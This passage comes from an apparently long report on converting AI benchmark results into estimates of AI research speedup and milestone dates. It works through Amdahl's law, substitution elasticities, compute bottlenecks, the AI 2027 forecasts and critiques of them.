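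In a forecast, a constant factor only causes a delay. The horizon has to double about 2.6 more times to make up for a factor of six, and then progress continues as before. If Naam is right that the difference is growing, the delay grows too.

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast starts when AI reaches the practical ceiling of RE-Bench, then adds separate gaps for the time needed to handle long projects, large codebases, missing feedback, connected projects and a company's own specialized work. Each gap ends at a milestone that includes all the earlier ones, so AI has to reach them in order. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with medians from about two weeks to a year and a half.

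Separate gaps make sense for a distant milestone, because a benchmark that AI has already mastered can't show how much harder the remaining work is. The modeler also has to name each obstacle. But the gaps give a date rather than a percentage, so they don't help estimate today's automated share, and the evidence for some of them is thin. For missing feedback, Lifland and Jurkovic looked at how much worse agents did on RE-Bench without best-of-k selection. That is a sensible comparison, but choosing the best of several scored attempts is only one way feedback helps.

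### Counting the same difference twice

All three methods can correct for the same problem, so combining them risks correcting for it twice. METR used its maintainers' decisions to recalculate time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes under automatic grading and about 8 minutes under the maintainers' standard, which METR describes as a roughly sevenfold overstatement. METR cautions that these horizons are unstable because the tasks do not vary much in length. The shorter horizon and the lower acceptance rate come from the same decisions about the same patches. In the worked example, a modeler who halved the success rate and also cut the horizon by a factor of six would get an automated share of about 12%, half of what either correction gives alone.

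Overlaps between corrections from separate studies are harder to notice. The agent had no help improving the patches that the maintainers rejected, whereas OpenAI's researchers often intervened before a task succeeded. Some of those interventions presumably fixed the kinds of problems that would make a maintainer reject a patch. Multiplying by one half for rejected patches and again by one half for interventions may therefore correct for some problems twice.

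A modeler can also count background knowledge twice. They may already have converted METR's contractor hours into the shorter time needed by engineers who know the project. A later correction that compares the agent with those engineers may then count the same advantage again. Poor research judgment creates a similar problem in models with a separate parameter for research taste. In those models, the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found should affect that parameter and not the automated share of coding.

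The gaps overlap because they involve some of the same obstacles. An agent that can work in a codebase of 500,000 lines has already learned much of what it needs to handle several connected projects. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore make the gap for connected projects very small. In their simulation, they also assume that if one gap turns out to be large, the others probably will too. Estimating each gap as if it were the only one and then adding them up would put the milestone too late.

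The worked example also depends on how the modeler treats work that is nearly usable. The 25% share gives no credit for the other half of the passing work. If people can repair that half in a third of the time it would take to do it themselves, as METR's rough estimate suggests, the agent saves another 17% of the laboratory's engineering hours, for a total of about 42% before subtracting review time. The 25% is the automated share in the strict sense, because it covers only work that AI does in place of people. The 42% is an estimate of hours saved, with repair time already subtracted, so subtracting it again when calculating coding uplift would be another case of double counting.

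## Converting automated work into a research speedup

The worked example ended with an agent that can do 25% of a laboratory's engineering hours to a usable standard. Research as a whole speeds up by much less than 25%, because people still have to do the other 75% of the engineering, engineering is only part of a researcher's job, and faster researchers have to share the same amount of experiment compute.

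### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it gives the speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. It works equally well for labor. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it g times faster than people, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / g)

The term 1 − f is the time people need for the remaining work, as a fraction of the original total, and f / g is the time AI needs for its share. If AI is so fast that its share takes almost no time, the formula becomes

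speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

An automated share of 25% then gives a coding uplift of 1.33. Kwa uses this shorter version in his model for METR. He assumes that automated tasks never hold up the rest, because AI either works much faster than people or works somewhat faster in many copies at once. People move to the tasks AI can't do, so each of those gets 1 / (1 − f) times as much human labor. His guess that AI could automate 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 implies a speedup of between 1.33 and 2.

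The speedup rises slowly at first and then steeply as the automated share of work grows. Going from 25% to 30% automation raises it from 1.33 to 1.43, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20. An error of five percentage points in the automated share therefore matters little today but could make a forecast badly wrong close to full automation.

To convert automated coding into automated research labor, a modeler needs to know what share of researchers' time goes to coding. Kwa (2026) uses 50% in a later analysis, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, though he is quite uncertain about it. If coding is half of research labor, the agent in the worked example does 12.5% of all research labor. The laboratory's researchers then get 1 / (1 − 0.125), or about 1.14, times as much work done.

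### Substitution between tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that a laboratory needs every task in fixed proportions. In practice, people do more of whatever has become cheap. If writing tests costs almost nothing, engineers can write many more of them and spend less time reading code line by line. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, and the AI Futures Model uses one to add up the labor on different coding tasks:

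L = (Σ wᵢ × Gᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the total effective coding labor, Gᵢ is the labor that people and AI together put into task i, and wᵢ is the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to 1. ρ sets how easily one task can substitute for another. At ρ = 1 the tasks are interchangeable, and as ρ falls toward minus infinity the function approaches Amdahl's law. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1 they are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

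The AI Futures Model sets ρ at about −2, so σ is one third and the tasks substitute for each other only slightly. Even that makes a difference. If AI can put practically unlimited labor into the tasks it has automated, the speedup is

(1 − f)^(−1.5)

which is 1.54 for a share of 25% and 2.83 for a share of 50%, compared with 1.33 and 2 under Amdahl's law. These are upper limits. If AI puts only as much labor into each automated task as people put into each remaining one, the result is the same as under Amdahl's law. Kwa leaves substitution out of his February model in order to be conservative.

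The same question arises between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. Kwa's later analysis gives a formula for it, which assumes that researchers divide their time in the best possible way both before and after AI:

U = (b × g^(σ−1) + 1 − b)^(1/(σ−1))

U is the ratio of research labor's output with AI to its output without AI, b is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is the coding uplift. The formula reduces to Amdahl's law at σ = 0 and approaches g^b as σ approaches 1. With b = 0.5, it gives the following results for the worked example and for a system that makes coding 100 times faster.

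| Elasticity σ | U if coding is 1.33 times faster | U if coding is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 10 |

A modeler who only wants to know today's speedup can therefore put off choosing σ, but the choice changes the result for the faster system by a factor of five.

### More workers or faster workers

Doubling the number of programmers on a project less than doubles its speed, because they have to coordinate, they sometimes duplicate each other's work, and some steps can't start until others finish. The AI Futures Model represents this by raising total coding labor to a power of about 0.5, so four times as much labor has the same effect as the original staff working twice as fast.

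Forecasters use "parallel uplift" for an increase in the amount of labor and "serial uplift" for an increase in everyone's speed. With an exponent of 0.5, the serial uplift is the square root of the parallel uplift, so a parallel coding uplift of 1.33 is equivalent to a serial uplift of 1.15. A modeler has to check which one a source reports before using its numbers, because the next step uses a different exponent for each.

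### Adding experiment compute

Most of the models combine labor with experiment compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, the special case of CES in which σ is exactly 1:

R = L^α × C^ζ

R is the rate at which the laboratory produces research, L is research labor, C is experiment compute, and the exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute each contribute. If compute stays the same, the research uplift is the factor by which labor increases, raised to the power α. Kwa puts labor's share of the combined exponent, α / (α + ζ), between 12% and 35%, and α + ζ between 0.8 and 1.

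With α at 0.3, the worked example's research uplift is 1.14^0.3, or about 1.04, so the laboratory makes software progress about 4% faster than it would without the agent. The following table compares this with other interpretations of the same benchmark result.

| Reading of the result | Share of engineering automated | Research labor | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success means half of research is automated | Not used | 2x | 2x |
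| No correction for real work | 50% | 1.33x | 1.09x |
| Corrected for unusable work | 25% | 1.14x | 1.04x |
| Corrected, but counting time saved on work that people repair | 42% | 1.27x | 1.07x |

Most of the fall in the speedup from 2 to 1.04 comes from parts of research that the benchmark didn't test. Allowing for labor outside engineering reduces the speedup to 1.33, and also allowing for compute reduces it to 1.09. The hard-to-measure difference between benchmark tasks and real engineering accounts for only the last 0.05.

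The labor exponent is uncertain too. At 0.12, the research uplift in the worked example is 1.02, and at 0.35 it is 1.05. Kwa's later analysis cites Greenblatt, who argues for a much higher exponent of roughly 0.55 on labor, with 0.45 on compute. But Greenblatt's exponent applies to serial labor, while Kwa's range applies to parallel labor. Taking the square root of parallel labor and then applying 0.55 is the same as using an exponent of 0.275, which is inside Kwa's range. Applying both the square root and an exponent of 0.3 would discount for parallel work twice.

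The right exponent depends on how the agent helps the laboratory. If it frees hours that researchers then spend on other projects, the effect resembles hiring more people, and 0.3 is reasonable. If it makes every researcher work 14% faster on the same project, 0.55 is better, and the research uplift is 1.08.

### Can labor replace compute?

With a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labor can make research arbitrarily fast on the same chips. The AI Futures Model instead treats labor and compute as slight complements, with ρ around −0.15 (σ about 0.87). Eli Lifland told Kwa that Cobb-Douglas would also allow infinite progress from infinite compute and a fixed staff, which Lifland considers implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible, and adds that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he forecasts, too little for the choice of function to affect his results much.

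Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies actually did. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company has a reason to use more compute per employee, and the size of its response shows how easily compute can replace labor. In their baseline model, σ is the slope in

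ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope came out at 2.58, so labor and compute would be strong substitutes.

The alternative model measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, which is research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model. The estimated elasticity, σ, is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional labor contributes nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it.

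The two results differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, which is what one would expect if compute and researchers were substitutes. But spending also shifted toward experiments as their price rose, as it would if researchers could not do without them. Which estimate is more relevant depends on whether a laboratory can learn what it needs from small experiments or has to test its ideas at close to frontier size.

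The data are too limited to settle this. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the alternative model's estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline estimate is also fragile, falling to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The 0.89 estimate is close to both the Cobb-Douglas value and the AI Futures Model's.

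The next table keeps compute fixed and uses a labor weight of 0.3 for every value of σ to isolate the effect of substitution. It does not reproduce the full models.

| Assumption | σ | Research uplift with 1.14x labor | With 10x labor | With 1,000x labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 1.04 | 2.9 | 148 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 1.04 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| AI Futures Model's elasticity | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
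| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | About 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For an agent like the one in the worked example, three of the four assumptions give the same speedup. With 1,000 times as much labor, the speedups differ by a factor of more than 100. Under the assumption in the third row, no amount of labor could speed research up by more than about 11 times.

Whether σ is above or below 1 is also the main technical disagreement about an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find an explosion plausible, because AI labor could grow faster than new ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require each software improvement to make the next one easier even with constant research effort, which they find fairly implausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute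 bottlenecks as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the question aside and models only how AI labor replaces human labor.

### What the calculation leaves out

Reviewing AI's work takes time, which the worked example ignores. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) includes review in its model of software production. In that model, when AI writes code by itself, only the amount people have time to review counts. In the worked example, half of the engineering work passes the tests but only half of that is usable, and someone has to review everything that passes to find the usable half. If reviewing work takes a quarter as long as doing it, review uses up 12.5% of engineering hours, half of what the agent saves, and the research uplift falls from 1.04 to 1.02.

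Agents also need compute, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running AI and the compute for experiments as separate inputs to research. If α is 0.3 and ζ is 0.7, a laboratory that moves 5% of its experiment compute to running agents loses about 3.5% of its research output. That would nearly cancel the 4% gain in the worked example.

The estimate also omits work that people do with AI but would never have done by hand, and including this work would raise it. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics as a single sanity check. Such work is worth something, but usually much less than the hours it would have taken a person. Epoch AI similarly points out that estimates of how long people would need to replicate code written with AI are an upper limit on the time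 saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of how people use AI at work.

Finally, the worked example assumes that AI does not speed up the half of research labor outside engineering. If AI made that half 10% faster, the output of research labor would rise from 1.14 to 1.21 times its original level under Amdahl's law, and the research uplift would rise from 1.04 to 1.06.

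### Testing AI 2027's conversions

*AI 2027* contains several such conversions, and the formulas show what each one assumes. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that agents able to reach the practical ceiling of RE-Bench might make many AI researchers 50% more productive. They expect this to speed up algorithmic progress by about 15% after accounting for compute bottlenecks. Since 1.5^0.34 is about 1.15, this implies a labor exponent of 0.34, near the top of Kwa's range. An exponent at the bottom of that range would give a speedup of only 5%. They also assume that algorithms account for half of overall AI progress, so a 15% speedup in algorithmic progress would make overall progress only 7% or 8% faster.

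The discount for compute is reasonable, but the 50% figure has less support. It comes from imagining agents that often do hours-long tasks but still need substantial supervision on real 8-hour tasks. Under Amdahl's law, a 50% rise in productivity requires AI to do a third of all research labor. If engineering is half of that labor, the agents would have to do two thirds of the engineering, and a high RE-Bench score does not show that they could.

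Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a superhuman coder that makes coding about 100 times faster, then estimate how this would change the way a laboratory runs experiments.

| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the compute to the most important project for a time | 1.5x to 3x |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2x to 2x |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2x to 2x |
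| Designing experiments that test more at once | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8x to 1x |

The largest factor depends on how fully a team can use its compute. A laboratory might normally give its most important team 20% of the compute. Giving that team all of it would make the team only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would have little useful work to do while the team wrote code. If code took almost no time to write, the team with all the compute could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished and go about five times faster. The factors in the table multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5, which they call a guess.

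The general formulas give a smaller speedup than Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier. If coding is half of research labor and becomes 100 times faster, labor output rises between 2 and 10 times, depending on how well coding substitutes for other work. Even with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, research speeds up only 1.5 to 3.5 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier is higher because most of its factors describe engineers getting more out of the same compute. It therefore depends on labor replacing compute fairly easily, which Whitfill and Wu's data could not establish.

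For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods:

- Decomposition: they multiplied the superhuman coder's 5 by further factors, such as better research taste and earlier stopping of bad experiments. The result was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.
- Surveys on parts of the question: they started with researchers who work 30 times faster and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time. Using informal polls, they guessed that this would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, for a speedup of about 7. Adding 30 times as many workers (3x), raising everyone to the level of the best researcher (2.5x) and subtracting something for lost diversity gave 26.
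- A direct survey: five current or former employees of leading AI companies had estimated how much faster AI progress would go with 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Their average was about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it to convert overall progress into software progress and multiplied by 2.5 for the quality of the researchers, which gave 24.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected 417 as too high and chose 25. The figures 26 and 24 share a factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. That factor is based on answers from eight of their friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would go 6.25 times faster than one staffed by its median researchers. The compute discount is also partly a judgment. Six AI safety researchers said they would work at 60% of their present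 speed with a tenth of the compute, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research.

The direct survey also shows why decomposition gives such high numbers. The same five people estimated the effects of individual changes, and those estimates multiplied to about 14, almost three times their direct answer. Multiplying overstates the combined effect because the changes overlap. For example, a laboratory that stops bad experiments early gains less from checking them for bugs beforehand. Kokotajlo and Lifland used decomposition alone for the superhuman coder, and they acknowledge that its implausible result for the superhuman AI researcher is a reason to think their estimate of 5 for the coder is too high.

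These multipliers apply only at the milestones, and a forecast also needs values for the years before them. *AI 2027* interpolated on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder has a multiplier of 5, a system halfway there from no uplift, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would have a multiplier of the square root of 5, or about 2.2. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that this interpolation was too optimistic and that a bug had made it worse. The earlier model also left out experiment compute as an input and did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research. Correcting these problems moved the forecast for full coding automation by years.

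### Why the share of code is misleading

Instead of estimating hours, some people use the fraction of code that AI writes, which is easy to count and often high. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier trained to recognize AI-written code on GitHub, and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. According to Kwa, people inside AI companies now write very little code by hand.

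Entering such a share into Amdahl's law gives large speedups. If AI wrote 90% of a company's code, the formula would give a tenfold speedup in coding. Greenblatt, on the Redwood Research blog, guessed that engineers at that point would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate lots of very low-value code.

The f in Amdahl's law is a share of the hours that the original work would take people, whereas AI's code share is a share of the lines written once people use AI. Suppose engineers write 1,000 lines a day by hand, and AI then adds 9,000 lines a day of dashboards and scripts that nobody would have written otherwise. AI now writes 90% of the code but saves the engineers no time.

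Demirer and colleagues measured how much the gains shrink between code and finished software. They combined records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their use of AI tools, then compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The figures below are the cumulative effects of using autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

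| Unit of output | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes them strong complements. If code and human effort each had a weight of one half, an infinite supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 26%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the app stores they studied, but no increase in total usage of new apps in any of them.

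The 1.3 multiplier for releases is not an estimate of research uplift, because some releases contain far more than others, the study has little information about quality, and a laboratory can learn from an experiment without releasing any software. But the table does show how much the result depends on the unit. A modeler would conclude that AI had multiplied output by 17 if they used lines of code, but by slightly less than three if they used commits.

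Total output is still a better starting point than AI's share of it, because it at least measures how much more people are producing. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa converts this into a multiple for research labor's output, U, with the formula U = M^b, where M is the multiple for code output and b is again the share of time spent on coding. If b is one half, research labor produces 2.83 times as much, and raising 2.83 to Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a research uplift of 1.77.

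The 2.83 estimate barely depends on σ, staying within 3% for values of σ between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' choices about how much code to write contain information about how valuable it is. The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks, though the margin of error was wide. Dividing by that factor cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4. With this smaller increase, research labor produces only 1.8 to 2.1 times as much in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Kwa thinks the true figure is probably above 2, and notes that others at METR disagree.

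Demirer and colleagues' data on developers provide another check on the unit. If these developers also spent half their time coding, the same formula would give 4.2 from their lines of code and 1.7 from their commits.

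## Converting scores into milestone dates

The research uplift of 1.04 in the worked example describes one agent at one time. A takeoff model also needs dates for milestones such as the superhuman coder. To estimate a date, a modeler has to extrapolate a trend in scores, decide which score level matters, and estimate how much work remains after AI reaches it.

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive in *AI 2027*. Benchmarks-and-gaps starts with RE-Bench scores and adds time for the obstacles that RE-Bench leaves out. Horizon extension continues METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland gives benchmarks-and-gaps significantly more weight because it estimates each obstacle separately, whereas horizon extension has to account for them all in one number, the required horizon.

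### When AI saturates RE-Bench

The calculation starts with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, which Lifland and Jurkovic define as an average score of 1.5. An agent may make several attempts and keep the best one, but it must not cost more than a person would for the same result. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve over time, so the forecasters fit a logistic function to the record scores:

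s(t) = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

U is the level at which scores stop rising, k sets the steepness, and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half of U.

Early scores contain little information about U, because an S-curve that levels off at 1 and one that levels off at 3 can look nearly the same at the start. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore chose U themselves, using a bell curve centered on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The resulting curve reached 1.5 in 2026, and moving U by 0.25 shifted that date by about half a year. Lower values of U would affect the date much more. With the same k, going from 0.6 (the record at the time) to 1.5 takes 25% longer if U is 1.75 than if it is 2.0, and scores never reach 1.5 if U is 1.5 or lower.

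However, the simulation used the forecasters' own saturation dates instead of the fitted curve. Lifland and FutureSearch, a forecasting company that took part in the project, both gave an 80% interval of September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. The forecasters expected the curve to be slightly too fast because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Some adjustment was reasonable, but Lifland's interval is more than four times as wide as Jurkovic's, although both had seen the same scores.

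### Adding the gaps

The forecast measures the work remaining after saturation in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The table gives each forecaster's median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Missing feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
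| Connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| A company's specialized work | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 43 | 33 | 75 |

The sums in the last row are not the forecasters' medians for the whole distance, because medians don't generally add. A gap can't be shorter than zero months, but it can be many times longer than its median. Suppose two gaps each have a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 1 to 36. If they are independent, the median of their total is about 17 months instead of 12, because a long gap adds more to the total than a short one subtracts. If both gaps are always long or short together, the median is exactly 12. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation uses a correlation of 0.7, so its median totals should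 be somewhat higher than the sums in the table.

FutureSearch's sum is more than twice Jurkovic's, even though FutureSearch has the shortest median for month-long projects. Most of the difference comes from missing feedback, large codebases and the catch-all category.

### Where the gap sizes come from

The gap for month-long projects is calculated from time horizons. Lifland thinks that an agent that has just saturated RE-Bench would complete about 60% of tasks that take people eight hours, which would give it an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours. The median required horizon for difficult coding projects is about 90 hours. Getting from 2.5 hours to 90 takes about five doublings, or about 15 months at three months each, which is a little less than the simulated medians of 18 and 16 months.

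The three-month doubling time is partly a guess. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and three and a half months since 2024. The forecasters chose a shorter time partly because they thought the trend might accelerate, and their 80% interval runs from half a month to 18 months.

There is also some data for cost and speed. In Epoch AI's figures, the price of a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold fall takes about ten months. But individual trends ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, so the same fall could take anywhere from 19 months to 6.

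Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. Those gaps make up 33% of Jurkovic's summed medians, 41% of Lifland's and 65% of FutureSearch's. One of them is a catch-all for obstacles nobody has thought of yet, so its estimate can't be based on data.

To estimate the delay from missing feedback, Lifland guessed that removing best-of-k selection would set agents back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because very hard-to-evaluate tasks differ from RE-Bench in more ways than the lack of best-of-k selection. He then multiplied by 10% to 50%, because an agent that can do huge coding projects would already have closed most of the gap. Lifland used the combined range calculated by the language model o3-mini, which was 0.8 to 45 months. If the three ranges are 80% intervals of independent lognormal distributions, the combined range should be 0.7 to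 27 months, with a median of about 4 months instead of 6.

Jurkovic's median estimate for the same gap is 3 months, which is lower than his own reasoning suggests. He started with 12 to 24 months and expected agents to have closed about half of that already, which leaves 6 to 12. But the simulation sets the median to the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, and he chose 0.5 and 18 months. He lowered the bottom end to allow for the possibility that skills learned on easily checked tasks would transfer well, and this lowered the median too.

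FutureSearch was more pessimistic about missing feedback. It noted that agents on RE-Bench used the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that depends so heavily on a score may do much worse without one, but the comparison doesn't show how many months of progress it would take to fix that.

### Allowing for AI speedups

The gaps are measured at the 2024 pace, so the forecast has to allow for AI speeding up research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that algorithmic progress will be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 when AI saturates RE-Bench. When the superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier is 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. In between, it rises exponentially:

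v(x) = v₀ × (v₁ / v₀)^x

where x is the fraction of the gaps that AI has crossed, v₀ is the multiplier at saturation and v₁ is the multiplier at the superhuman coder. Algorithms account for only half of AI progress in this forecast, and AI doesn't speed up the growth of compute, so the overall pace is (1 + v) / 2.

With Lifland's medians, v rises from about 1.17 to 8.5, reaching 3.2 at the halfway point. The overall pace rises from 1.1 times the 2024 pace to almost 5 times, so crossing 43 months of gaps takes about 22 calendar months. The midpoint of Lifland's saturation interval is in late 2026. Adding 22 months to that, then subtracting one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones, gives autumn 2028. The full simulation's median was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

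The forecast depends heavily on the estimated AI speedups, but the RE-Bench scores contribute nothing to those estimates. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal compared Lifland's simulation with a version that had no AI speedups, and the median date was four years later without them.

In all the simulations, 2027 was one of the most likely single years, even when the median was later, because the distributions have an early peak and a long tail. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was meant to be what the writers thought most likely, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. A modeler should therefore not use the scenario's 2027 date as a median for the superhuman coder.

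### Extrapolating the time horizon

Horizon extension needs a starting horizon H₀, a required horizon H* and a doubling time τ. The number of doublings is n = log₂(H* / H₀). If every doubling takes equally long, the time to the required horizon is

T = τ × n

If each doubling takes a fraction d of the time the previous one took, it is

T = τ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Lifland and Jurkovic started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of work (about 240 hours), while Lifland's was 10 years (20,000 hours), with an interval from one month to 1,200 years.

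Lifland thinks a time horizon of six months would be enough on a laboratory's real tasks if the best engineers provided the human times. He raised the requirement to 10 years for an extended version of METR's task suite, for two reasons. METR's contractors are slower than the best engineers, and had taken 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to resolve issues in METR's code. METR's tasks also leave out obstacles such as poor feedback.

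The table shows how long it would take to reach different horizons from 15 minutes, before any AI speedup.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years of work | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

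Lifland's requirement takes over two years longer to reach than Jurkovic's on the constant trend, but only eight months longer on the accelerating one. The gap shrinks because the doublings on the accelerating trend, however many are needed, never take more than τ / (1 − d), or 45 months, in total. The choice of curve can therefore change the milestone date more than the choice of required horizon does.

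Lifland gave the accelerating and constant trends a 45% chance each, while Jurkovic gave them 40% and 50%. Both gave 10% to a trend in which each doubling takes longer than the last. They added a median of four months for reaching the cost and speed required of a superhuman coder, then allowed for AI speedups. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027.

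The correction for real work also delays the milestone date by about a year, because a sixfold shorter horizon requires 2.6 extra doublings at 4.5 months each. A modeler who has already raised the required horizon to allow for obstacles in real work, as Lifland did, should not also apply this correction.

### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of both methods. One of its main targets was the accelerating curve, which reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. A reader who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

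In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This removes the absurd result but doesn't show that doublings get easier, so the forecasters give two further arguments for that claim.

The first argument concerns AI that is much better than people at everything. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI system that could do every task people can do would have an infinite horizon. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. But this argument doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Lifland guesses that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he found that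 his curve accelerated too much before that. He kept the curve because he couldn't find a better one that was as simple.

The other argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Those skills help with almost any long project, so learning them could lengthen the horizon quickly. titotal doubts this because AI has far more examples and tutorials to learn from when tasks are short. An amateur who follows tutorials may be able to do a week's programming, but a year-long project requires somebody with experience.

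METR's data can't determine which curve to extrapolate. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 available data points, and they fit about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that one can draw many different lines through the data and reach different conclusions.

titotal also ran the model backward to check it against the past. It implied that in 2022 research had gone at only 0.6 times the speed it would have had with no AI at all, which makes no sense. The cause was an error in the code that interpolated the speedups. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, the code used the geometric mean, 3.06, when it should have used

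1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Fixing this moved the median later by nine months. In the benchmarks-and-gaps example, the same change would lengthen the 22 months to about 26. Running a model backward takes little work, and here it exposed an error that had a large effect on the forecast.

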